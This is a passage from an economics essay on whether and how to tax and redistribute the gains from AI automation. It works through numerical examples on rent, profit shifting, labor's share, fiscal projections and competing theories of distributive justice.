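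Jonathan Ostry, Andrew Berg and Charalambos Tsangarides, economists at the International Monetary Fund, looked at redistribution more directly in *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth* (2014). They measured it in a large set of countries as the gap between the Gini coefficients before and after taxes and transfers. Countries that redistributed more generally did not grow more slowly. Countries with less inequality after redistribution grew faster, and their periods of growth lasted longer. Ostry and his colleagues found some sign of harm to growth only where redistribution was already among the highest in their sample.

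A comparison of countries cannot show whether growth or redistribution came first. A country with a stable government and steady growth may find it easier to collect taxes and pay transfers, which would make redistribution look more harmless than it is. The Gini measure also does not show how the government raised the money. Two countries could reduce inequality by the same amount, one with a consumption tax and the other with a tax on investment, with quite different effects on growth. Both this study and Hope and Limberg's cover economies in which most income came from work, so neither can show what a heavy tax on capital would do if machines produced nearly everything.

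### Telling rent from a reward for risk

Much of the case for taxing AI companies rests on the idea that their profits are rent, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of those profits is rent. Boll and colleagues report that the wealth of California's billionaires grew by 144 percent between 2023 and 2025, fueled by the AI boom, and that of the four richest by 322 percent. A normal return would have been perhaps 10 percent over two years. But these gains are a poor measure of rent, because share prices depend on expected profits that may never come, and a list of billionaires leaves out everyone whose bet failed.

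Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion to develop a new AI model, knowing that only one will succeed and that it will earn $150 billion. The winner's $140 billion profit overstates the true rent, which is at most $50 billion because the ten companies together spent $100 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's profit, the winner keeps $80 billion of its earnings. A one-in-ten chance of $80 billion is worth $8 billion, less than the $10 billion each company has to spend, so none of them would try.

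A government can avoid this by sharing the losses too, even if it doesn't know how much of the profit is rent. Suppose it takes $70 billion from the winner and pays each of the nine losers half of what they lost, or $45 billion in total. It keeps $25 billion, which is half of the true rent. Each company now risks only $5 billion of its own money for a one-in-ten chance of $75 billion, so the bet is as attractive as it was without the tax. Norway does something like this with oil, refunding much of the cost when a company drills and finds nothing.

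Under American tax law, the government shares only part of a company's losses. A company can deduct a loss from future profits, but these deductions can offset no more than 80 percent of its profit in any year, and a company that fails has no future profits. A large company can immediately deduct losses on a failed AI project from the profits of its other businesses. The corporate tax therefore burdens a start-up more than an established rival making the same risky investment, and raising the rate would widen the gap. Refunding losses would fix this, but the government would have to pay billions of dollars to failed AI companies, which few politicians would want to defend.

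Competition makes rent even harder to find. In the example, each company expects to gain, so more companies would enter. If the number reached 15, they would together spend $150 billion to earn $150 billion, leaving no rent, although the winner would still look hugely profitable. A tax on half of the winner's profit would then reduce the number of companies from 15 to 8. Whether that is a loss depends on what the other seven would have done. If they would all have built much the same model, society would save $70 billion of duplicated spending. If some would have built something different or reached the result years earlier, everyone would lose those benefits.

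One way to measure the rent would be to compare all the money invested in AI in a given year, including money put into ventures that failed, with everything those investments eventually earned. The result would not be known for many years, probably too late to help a government choose a tax rate.

### What can leave the country

Even a tax that falls only on rent can drive companies away if they can earn the same rent elsewhere. Immediate deductions do not prevent this. If a project would make $50 million above its normal return in either of two countries, the company will prefer the one that takes less of the $50 million.

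An AI company can move its profits abroad more easily than its staff, computers or customers. Suppose an American company earns $100 from customers at home, and its subsidiary in a low-tax country owns the rights to the model. If the subsidiary charges $60 for using the model, the company reports $60 less profit in the United States, although its operations haven't moved. The 2017 tax law set a minimum tax of 10.5 percent on most such foreign profits, half the domestic rate of 21 percent, so the arrangement could save the company up to $6.30. This reduces government revenue but hardly changes output. Governments can limit this profit shifting by bringing the two rates closer together.

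An AI model is a file that a company can copy to another country within hours. The copy is of little use without computers to run it, and export rules or security concerns may stop a company from moving its best models. But the company can choose which country's computers handle each request, so a tax on running models in one country would push some of the work to others.

Data centers cannot move, but a company choosing where to build one can compare many countries with enough electricity and fast connections. A government that raised its tax would therefore keep collecting from existing data centers for a while but see fewer new ones. Revenue from the existing ones might soon fall too. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year, as Albrecht suggests, owners have to decide every few years whether to install new chips in the same building or somewhere else. The building, power lines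 and grid connection last much longer, which gives owners some reason to stay.

Investment abroad can increase investment at home. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the 2017 law led American multinationals to build more abroad, which also raised their investment in the United States. A company that expands overseas may need more engineering and equipment at home. The same may be true of AI companies that develop models in one country and sell them everywhere, but it seems less likely for two data centers that do identical work.

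Customers move least, so a tax on AI services where people buy them, or on a company's sales in each country, is the hardest to avoid by moving.

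## Whether growth can make up for labor's smaller share

How much a government would need to redistribute depends on how far automation reduces people's earnings, which depends on whether output grows fast enough to make up for labor's smaller share.

### How fast output would have to grow

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok calculated how much growth would make up for a smaller labor share. He assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would keep receiving 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is 34 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Labor's share can then fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. With 10 percent growth, output is more than twice as large, and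 the share can fall to 28 percent.

He applies this to three views of AI. The last column is the yearly transfer that would put workers as a group back where they would have been without AI.

| View of AI | Growth per year | Labor's share after ten years | Workers' total pay compared with no AI | Transfer needed, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces few tasks and saves little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 5% lower | 2.7% |
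| It also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | 5% higher | none |
| It replaces most work and growth soars | 10% | 22.9% | 19% lower | 5.3% |

Tabarrok finds the last row the most surprising because the transfer is manageable even though workers receive less than a quarter of output. In that row, labor's share shrinks by about 9 percent a year while output grows by 10 percent, so after ten years workers earn about as much in total as they do now. The transfer only has to replace the ordinary pay growth they missed.

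The result depends on AI both displacing labor and raising growth. If labor's share fell to 22.9 percent and output grew by 7 percent a year, the transfer would have to be 14 percent of output. At 5 percent growth it would be 22 percent, close to all the tax American governments now collect. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution would become very difficult if AI cut labor's share without much growth.

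Whether growth can make up for labor's smaller share depends on how much money each machine saves. If software does a $100 job for $10, $90 becomes available to buy something else. If it does the job for $95, the worker loses $100 and society saves only $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies that save this little "so-so" technologies. A country could automate a lot of work with them and still have little growth to share.

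Tabarrok also suggests that the government could provide much of the compensation by replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of output, with a consumption tax. But in the scenario where workers lose most, labor's share is 22.9 percent, and payroll taxes at today's rates would raise only about 2.3 percent of output. Abolishing them would then cover less than half of the 5.3 percent needed. It would also do nothing for people without jobs, who, as he says, would need direct payments.

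### Where labor's share stands

Labor's share of American output fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the government began measuring it in 1947 (Roytburg 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of output. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

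These figures are lower than Tabarrok's 60 percent partly because they measure different things. The 49.6 percent leaves out self-employed people's earnings. The 52.8 percent counts sales taxes as income divided between workers and owners, although neither receives them. If a shop takes in $110, pays $10 of that in sales tax and spends $60 on wages, labor's share is 55 percent with the tax included and 60 percent without it. Haver Analytics, which leaves such taxes out, finds that labor's share was fairly steady for decades after the Second World War and then fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022.

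The starting level of labor's share matters little for Tabarrok's argument, because at 5 percent growth any starting share can fall by a quarter of its value over ten years. The direction of change matters more, and all of these American measures have fallen since 2000.

AI does not seem to have caused much of the fall in labor's share so far. Haver Analytics saw no sign of an AI effect in data up to early 2026. Gregory Daco, EY-Parthenon's chief economist, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record margins came mostly from a decade of older automation, cost cutting and capital spending.

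Growth is not yet fast enough to make up for a falling share either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. With labor's share at about 53 percent, losing one percentage point a year would cancel nearly all of that growth for workers. Companies are spending heavily on AI servers, but Roytburg notes that much of this equipment is imported. An imported server adds to investment but is subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to output until it is used.

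Past falls in labor's share may have helped workers. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the United States accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They argue that an economy with a lot of capital per worker does better with methods that rely more on machines, which raise output per hour by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in labor's share raises American wages by 2.4 percent.

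That estimate is fragile because it depends on the units in which they measure capital. Their formula relies mainly on the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Suppose capital is $220 per hour worked and labor's share is 60 percent. A 1 percent fall in the share then raises wages by about 2.4 percent if the formula uses dollars, but lowers them by about 1.9 percent if it uses thousands of dollars. Because changing the units reverses the result when nothing in the economy has changed, the formula is a poor guide to whether further automation would raise wages. Autor and Kausik also warn that they would expect wages to fall if labor's share falls because companies gain market power.

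The average wage can also rise while many people's wages fall behind. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades to automation. The groups whose wages fell behind had specialized in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Productivity grew only modestly over the same period, so there was little extra output with which to compensate them.

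### How much growth AI might bring

Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise productivity by a total of less than 0.66 percent over ten years, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives his figure as 0.71 percent and contrasts it with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which output grows by as much as 18 percent a year.

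Acemoglu makes his forecast by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI can profitably take on within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average saving on each, about 14 percent. This method is standard economics, so the forecast's accuracy depends on those two numbers. He based the first on judgments made in 2023 about what language models could do, and models have become far more capable since. But a task counts toward that share only if firms use AI for it, and many firms have been slow to adopt AI.

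The Congressional Budget Office is nearly as cautious. Dynan and colleagues report that it expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private economy over the next decade.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use one model to represent forecasts of both small and large economic effects from AI. Their working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In the model, AI takes over or assists with some share of tasks, and only office and professional jobs are directly exposed to it. The paper does not assign probabilities to its three scenarios for 2030.

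| Scenario | Share of tasks AI affects | Output compared with no AI | Labor's share | Workers' total pay compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 59.4% | +0.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 56.1% | +1.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | 45.2% | +0.5% |

The gain in output is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but workers as a group gain about 1 percent or less in both. In this model, growth does little more than make up for labor's smaller share, at least by 2030. Nearly all of the additional income in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than it would have been.

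How workers fare depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. When AI makes machines more useful, firms want more of them. If savers supply plenty of capital at the usual return, competition between firms passes the gains on to workers, but if capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI if capital is unlimited at the usual return. It is 9 percent lower if owners supply only 1 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in what firms pay to use it, and 9.7 percent higher if they supply 3 percent more, as the main version assumes.

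The Danish evidence on wealth taxes suggests that savers respond less than the main version assumes, when both responses are measured against the return after depreciation. The average wage would then change by between a 9 percent loss and a gain of about 10 percent. Foreign savers could supply more capital, though probably not if every country wanted more machines at once. A tax that discouraged investment during such a boom would therefore harm workers more than it does now.

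Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) summarizes a large survey of economists and AI experts, who expect less dramatic growth. If AI's abilities advance extremely fast by 2030, they expect output to grow by about 3.5 percent a year by 2050, up from 2.4 percent in 2025, and only 55 percent of adults to be in the labor force. Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains only about 5 percent of the variation in their forecasts, so they mostly disagree about how a given level of ability would affect the economy. By Tabarrok's arithmetic, ten years of 3.5 percent growth would allow labor's share to fall from 60 to about 52 percent.

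### Who loses when the total holds steady

Tabarrok calculates that workers would need no transfer in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, because their total pay is no lower than it would have been without AI. But pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower, and there are about a fifth fewer of those jobs than in mid-2026. Total pay for this work is 31 percent lower than it would have been. Pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher, because electricians and builders are scarce, and those workers' gains roughly cancel the losses. Unemployment is 11.9 percent, higher than in the worst year after the 2008 financial crisis.

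Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the office workers' lost income would take about 9 percent of output, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off, so the transfer would be affordable. They add that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to technological change, and that communities hurt by Chinese imports mostly received no such help.

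Even 9 percent may be too low. The model assumes that an office manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. But displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less than before, and those who change occupation lose the most. The government would also have to work out who had lost income because of AI. If it could not, and instead paid everyone the same amount, most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

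### Whether the state shares in the growth

A transfer of 5 or 9 percent of output is affordable if tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, but revenue usually grows more slowly than output when income moves from wages to capital.

Bastani and colleagues modeled this for the European Union, where governments take about 37 percent of income from work and about 20 percent of income from capital. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of the tasks in private business and 2.5 percent of those in public services. Each of these tasks initially costs 20 percent less than it did with a person doing it. Output rises by 12 percent, and labor's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points.

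Before automation, workers receive about €52 of every €100 of output and owners of capital receive €48. Governments collect €28.60 from the two groups together. After automation, output rises to €112, of which workers receive €53 and owners €59, and governments collect €31.20. Government revenue grows by 9 percent, while output grows by 12 percent.

The change in the deficit depends on how much governments spend on schools, hospitals and other public services, which cost about 18 percent of output at the start. If people want 11 percent more of these services as they get richer, and governments provide them, spending rises as fast as output but revenue does not, so the deficit grows by 0.87 percent of output. About nine-tenths of that growth comes from the shift toward lightly taxed capital income. The rest comes from a 2.8 percent rise in wages, which makes public services more expensive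 because they use a lot of labor.

If governments freeze public services at their old level, the cost falls by about 2 percentage points of output, and the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. Schools and hospitals then stay the same while private consumption grows by 17 percent. Governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit. Growth therefore pays for better public services, but for less improvement than people would want.

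Automating public services faster, so that hospitals and schools keep pace with private firms, makes the deficit grow slightly more, by 0.92 percent of output. The wages that hospitals save become income for the owners of machines, which governments tax less than wages, and people ask for more services because the economy is richer.

Pensions and other cash benefits could easily change the result. The model assumes that they grow as fast as output. If governments raised them only in line with prices, spending on them would fall by about 2 percent of output. That would more than cover the larger deficit, but pensioners' incomes would fall behind everyone else's. If foreign investors own all the additional machines and each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 percent of output, even with frozen services. If governments instead tax capital where firms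 use it, the deficit grows by only 0.8 percent of output when services keep up with demand. For European countries that use American AI, the location where profits are taxed may therefore matter more than the rate of economic growth.

American projections follow the same pattern. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half point of productivity growth a year would reduce federal debt after 30 years by 39 percent of output. Only 2 of those 39 points come from revenue growing faster than output, while 30 come from spending growing more slowly than output, partly because Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise only with prices. Congress has usually kept much of the rest of the budget roughly steady as a share of output, so Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may never happen.

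Gordon and Patel point out that even with the largest reduction in those scenarios, debt would still rise from 101 percent of output now to about 126 percent by 2056. That reduction comes in the scenario that is harshest for workers and assumes the fastest growth. They report that debt would fall below its present share of output if the government taxed the additional capital income at ordinary rates.

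TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarizes a study by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab. They project that rapid growth from AI would bring in up to $216 billion more federal revenue in 2030, and that the gain would be about twice as large if labor kept its share of income. Axios compares the gain with the $2.2 trillion deficit expected that year.

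ITIF is less concerned. It calculates that federal revenue would fall below its starting level of $4.7 trillion only if labor's share dropped from 57 to 52 percent in a single year, or to about 21 percent over ten years. Labor's share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year over the past 73 years.

ITIF's test is easy to pass because it requires only that revenue not fall in dollars, and the economy it models grows by more than 4 percent a year, including inflation. After ten years, $4.7 trillion would be about 11 percent of output instead of 17 percent, and it would buy less than it does now. Long before labor's share reached 21 percent, the government would have trouble paying for pensions and health care, whose costs rise with prices and wages. ITIF does make the test harder to pass in one respect, by assuming that income moving from workers to owners yields no tax.

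For RAND, Price and Suresh consider two cases, one in which AI replaces all human work and one in which it replaces 10 percent of workers. They find that the result depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how much AI companies can charge. Even if the 10 percent find similar work at similar pay, revenue would fall in the meantime as it does in a recession.

Suppose a company pays a clerk $100 a day, and AI can do the job at a cost of $10. If a single AI company controls the technology, it might charge $90, and $80 of the old wage becomes profit, taxed at a lower rate than the clerk's pay. If many companies compete, the price falls to about $10, leaving little profit to tax. Price and Suresh warn that cheap AI could reduce prices so widely that federal revenue falls even though people can buy as much as before.

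But once someone spends the $90 saved, it becomes another person's wage or profit, which the government can tax. Revenue would fall for long only if the savings went unspent, or if the central bank failed to stop a fall in the general price level. Cheap AI would also reduce some of the government's own costs. Competition is therefore less of a threat to public finances than RAND's summary suggests, though displaced workers would still lose their pay before other people's spending created new jobs.

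In Tabarrok's fastest scenario, the tax increase needed depends heavily on whether public spending grows with output. Labor's share falls by 37 points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the American tax rate on labor is about 20 points higher than the rate on equipment. With that gap, federal revenue might fall from 17 percent of output to a little under 10. Because output is more than twice as large, that would still pay for everything the government would have provided without AI, with about 1.6 percent of output to spare. Workers need a transfer of 5.3 percent of output, so taxes would have to rise by nearly 4 percent of output. If public spending kept pace with output, taxes would have to rise by almost 13 percent of output.

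## How much inequality should count when everyone can gain

Economists could agree on how much a tax increase would reduce output and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Okun compared redistribution to carrying money in a leaky bucket, and how much leakage economists would accept depends on how they weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If automation makes everyone richer but capital owners richer much faster, the case for redistribution also depends on whether the gap itself matters.

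### What a dollar is worth to different people

Economists express these judgments as welfare weights, which measure how much it matters that a particular person has one more dollar. Suppose one person has an income of $20,000 a year, another has $200,000, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. A dollar then does ten times as much good for the poorer person. If the government takes $10 from the richer person and $9 is lost, the remaining $1 does the poorer person as much good as the $10 did the richer one. With these weights, the transfer is worthwhile if less than 90 percent is lost.

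If automation doubles both incomes, a dollar is worth half as much to each person as before, but still ten times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one. A transfer that loses 90 percent of the money still breaks even, so growth alone does not weaken this case for redistribution. If the poorer person's income doubles while the richer person's grows tenfold, the income ratio rises to 50 to 1, and a transfer that loses 98 percent breaks even.

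Okun would accept losing 60 percent of the money moved from rich families to poor ones. The rich families in his example had nine times the income of the poor ones, so if a dollar's worth falls in proportion to income, he could have accepted a loss of 89 percent. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use a common assumption that gives more weight to the poor, under which a dollar's worth falls with the square of consumption. Americans near the top consume about four times as much as those near the bottom, so under this assumption a dollar is worth about 16 times as much to the poorer group. A government that could move money without loss would accept that gap only if it cared 16 times as much about the richer group. Real governments lose some of the money they move, so the gap does not show that they care so unequally.

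Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, show how these judgments combine with people's responses. For a flat income tax whose revenue goes equally to everyone,

best tax rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + e)

Here e is the elasticity of income with respect to the share of it people keep after tax. The weight g is the harm from collecting a dollar in proportion to income, divided by the good from paying it out equally. If g is 0.5, the harm is half the good.

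| Weight g | Best rate if e = 0.25 | Best rate if e = 0.5 | Best rate if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two people who both believe the elasticity is 0.25 can favor tax rates of 80 and 50 percent because one gives taxpayers' losses no weight (g = 0) and the other gives them a weight of 0.75. The same gap can arise when both set g at zero but one believes the elasticity is 0.25 and the other believes it is 1, though better evidence could settle only this second disagreement.

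As the elasticity approaches zero, the best rate approaches 100 percent for any g below 1. So if automation made output depend very little on people's effort, even a slight preference for equality would justify a rate near 100 percent. Many people would object to that rate even if it didn't reduce output. Saez and Stantcheva's approach can account for this objection by letting the weights depend on how much tax a person already pays. A rich person's next dollar then counts for more as her tax bill grows, and the best rate stays below 100 percent even if nobody changes their behavior in response to tax.

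The weights can also favor people from disadvantaged backgrounds. They are less likely to have high incomes, so this too supports taxing high incomes, though less strongly in a country where children of poor parents often do well. This reason for redistribution would become stronger if wealth came to depend mainly on inheritance, as Trammell and Patel predict.

Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method works only for evaluating small changes to an existing tax system. It cannot rank two very different systems, which is a serious limit when comparing today's taxes with those proposed for an economy without work.

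### When everyone has enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that inequality is not bad in itself. In his view, a person has enough when she could reasonably be content with what she has, given her own aims and circumstances, however much others have.

Suppose the person with $20,000 needs $40,000 to have enough. On the strictest version of this view, a dollar for her outweighs any number of dollars from someone with $200,000, so a transfer is acceptable even if 99 percent of it leaks away. Once growth doubles her income, she has enough, and even a 1 percent leak is too much, although the same growth left the ten-to-one case unchanged.

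One intermediate position is that a dollar's worth depends on the income a person has left after $10,000 of basic needs. A dollar is then worth 19 times as much to the poorer person at first and 13 times as much after both incomes double. Further growth brings the ratio closer to ten but never below it.

On Frankfurt's view, growth removes the case for redistribution only if it reaches everyone. A person who loses her job and owns nothing may have no income however fast output grows, so she would need a transfer for as long as she could not find work. A small tax could pay for it. If output grew tenfold, the 5 percent tax discussed earlier would fund about $44,000 a year for every American, and someone who accepted Frankfurt's view and counted $40,000 as enough would have no reason to collect more.

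*Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) finds serious problems in Frankfurt's arguments that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and concludes that his view needs to give some priority to the worse off. Suppose $40,000 is enough and the government has $1,000 to give. It could bring someone with $39,000 up to that line, or help someone with $5,000 who would remain far below it. If only the number of people who have enough counts, the money should go to the first person, which seems wrong.

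It may also be hard to set the line without considering what other people have. Trammell and Patel expect very rich people to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beaches but to have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. Other people's wealth would then matter little to someone who wanted a decent house and good food, but a great deal to someone whose family had always lived near one of those beaches.

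### Who deserves the income from machines

Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, rejects weighing one person's dollars against another's. He imagines a society of equals in which an entrepreneur invents something that everyone chooses to buy for $100. The buyers are better off, and the entrepreneur is much richer than they are. Mankiw thinks people's income should match what they contribute, so the entrepreneur deserves the money. From this point of view, he writes, a top tax rate of 75 percent would be wrong "even ignoring any incentive effects."

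On this view, even a tax that falls only on rent can do harm. Mankiw may find it unjust to take most of a star footballer's pay, because the fans paid willingly for what he contributed.

Mankiw mainly objects to welfare weights because they lead to policies most people reject. Tall people earn more on average, so height tells the government something about earning ability. In *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010), Mankiw reports a calculation with Weinzierl in which a tall person who earns $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more tax than a short person with the same income. If Mirrlees's government could see everyone's skill, it would choose equal consumption for everyone, which would leave the most able worst off because they would work the most. Korinek and Juelfs reach the same result and use it as a benchmark, while Mankiw takes it as a reason to look for another theory.

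Mankiw also criticizes the idea that redistribution is insurance people would have bought before they knew whether they would be born rich or poor. He argues that they would also have insured themselves against kidney failure, and that this would justify making healthy people donate a kidney. The economist Robert Solow, in a reply excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, thinks kidneys and bank accounts are different. Solow also objects that Mankiw writes as if the richest 1 percent were mainly innovators like Steve Jobs.

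Mankiw's principle still allows some redistribution. Rich people can owe more for the courts and police that protect their property. Governments can also tax people to reduce poverty, because many people want less poverty but would prefer that others pay to reduce it.

In *Poor Arguments for the Rich?*, the philosopher Baumann argues that Mankiw has not settled what makes a person deserving, how to measure it, or how much income a given amount of it should bring. Automation makes the first question harder. If software cuts a translator's pay by 90 percent, by Mankiw's standard she deserves only a tenth as much as before, although she translates just as well.

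The owners of the software are a harder case for him. In 2010, he argued in part that rich people now work for their money. Among the richest 0.01 percent of Americans, the share of income from capital had fallen from 71 percent in 1929 to 33 percent in 2007. Automation would probably raise that share again. Someone who saved from her wages or risked her money on a new company has contributed something, but a grandson who inherits her shares has contributed very little. Trammell and Patel expect income in a fully automated economy to have almost no connection to merit.

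Mankiw counts the philosopher Robert Nozick as an ally, but Nozick's theory gives the grandson a much stronger claim than Mankiw's does. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received, by exchange or as a gift, from someone who was entitled to it. They don't have to deserve it, so an heir's claim is as good as a founder's.

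Nozick's view makes it very important how the first owner acquired the property. He thought that a person could claim an unowned resource only if this left no one else worse off, and that past injustices should be corrected. If Sanders is right that AI companies built their models from material that belongs to everyone, Nozick's principles would support making them give up some of their gains. The same principles would not support taxing a company that had paid for all its data just because it became rich.

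### Wealth and political power

Someone who does not mind others living in luxury may still mind them having more say over the laws. Influence depends on relative wealth, so growth does not solve this problem. A billionaire who spends 1 percent of a $10 billion fortune on campaigns and lobbying spends $100 million, as much as a million people giving $100 each. If everyone became ten times richer, the billionaire and the small donors could all spend ten times as much, and their relative influence would stay the same.

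Trammell and Patel describe how inequality could reinforce itself as rich people push for laws and technologies that make them richer still. They also discuss a theory that democracy spread because industrial economies depended on large numbers of workers, who could organize. Workers replaced by machines would lose that leverage, and a government with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support.

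Trammell and Patel do not think democracy has to fail. They argue that people whose work nobody needs can still have power because they are able to do damage, and that a society could deliberately keep some of this power widely shared. They compare this to going to the gym once jobs no longer keep people fit. But this kind of power is hard to limit, since a group able to force concessions from the rich might also be able to do terrible harm. Giving citizens a right to switch off some machines, as Trammell and Ho imagine, would be a safer version.

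This is an argument about what could happen, and Trammell and Patel do not measure how much influence money buys. California's vote against a billionaire tax is also weak evidence, since it might reflect the influence of rich people or a fear of losing the income tax they pay.

A consumption tax is not enough for anyone who worries about power, because it leaves ownership concentrated. State ownership would shift control from rich families to officials, which could be just as dangerous.

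### What work provides besides pay

Jobs can also give people a routine, companionship, status and a sense of purpose. Korinek and Juelfs value a job at the amount of money that would leave a person just as well off without it. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year and would be as happy with $30,000 and her time back. If software can do her job for $5,000 a year, her employer could pay her $30,000 a year to leave and still save $5,000. A teacher on the same salary who loves his work might need $60,000 to be as happy without it. For some people no amount would be enough, and Korinek and Juelfs conclude that these people should keep working even if their work adds nothing to output.

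They suggest that most people are like the clerk, because a Gallup report found that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide, and 65 percent in the United States, are not engaged in their work. This is weak evidence, since a bored employee may still depend on her colleagues and routine. Asking people whether they would prefer a job or a guaranteed income would be more direct, but their answers would depend on the size of the payment and whether their friends still worked. Most would also be guessing about a life they had never tried. Recipients in the cash trials worked only slightly less, but they knew the payments would stop.

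Korinek and Juelfs also find that the best subsidy for an hour of work equals its benefit to other people plus any benefit to the worker that she overlooks. If these are worth $3 and $2, the subsidy is $5. It does not depend on what the hour produces, so it would be justified even in a job that a machine could do more cheaply. Growth would raise the subsidy. If the benefits stayed the same but people became so much richer that a dollar was worth half as much to them, it would be $10.

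The side effects of work can also be harmful overall. Commuters slow each other down, people work long hours to outrank their colleagues, and some would be happier if they spent more time with their families. When the harms outweigh the benefits, a government should discourage work. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people could easily agree on the size of these effects, and they expect that societies will eventually find better ways than jobs to provide company and stability.

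Before that happens, automation could do harm that nobody takes into account. A worker might gladly accept a payment to leave her job and be lonely a year later, which her employer had no reason to consider. The loss of standing probably also depends on how many others are out of work. Being the only person on a street without a job may be painful, but much less so if hardly anyone has one.

### When a policy counts as a loss

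In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, a much higher consumption tax reduces output by a fifth but greatly raises total well-being, so whether the policy is a gain depends on which measure one uses.

Suppose an economy has 90 people who own little and earn $40,000 each, and 10 owners who receive $400,000 each. Automation makes all of them richer. With light taxes, the 90 would have $50,000 each and the owners $1.55 million each. Heavy taxes would reduce output somewhat, leaving the 90 with $70,000 each and the owners with $1.07 million each.

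| What counts | Light taxes | Heavy taxes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | $20 million | $17 million | Light |
| Income, with a dollar's worth falling in proportion to it | The 90 have $50,000 | The 90 have 40% more, the owners 31% less | Heavy |
| Everyone having at least $45,000 | All do | All do | Neither |
| Everyone having at least $60,000 | Only the owners do | All do | Heavy |
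| Owners' share of income, as a rough guide to their power | 78% | 63% | Heavy |
| Owners keeping what they acquired justly | $1.55 million each | $1.07 million each | Light |

The heavy taxes lose about 63 cents of every dollar they take from the owners, slightly more than Okun would accept, though the families he had in mind were much less unequal. Whether the owners are worse off depends on the starting point, since heavy taxes leave each of them $480,000 worse off than light taxes would, but $670,000 better off than before automation.

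Total income also leaves out the value of free time. Deadweight loss accounts for it, but not for what colleagues and neighbors might lose when people leave their jobs, or for benefits of work that the people leaving hadn't noticed.
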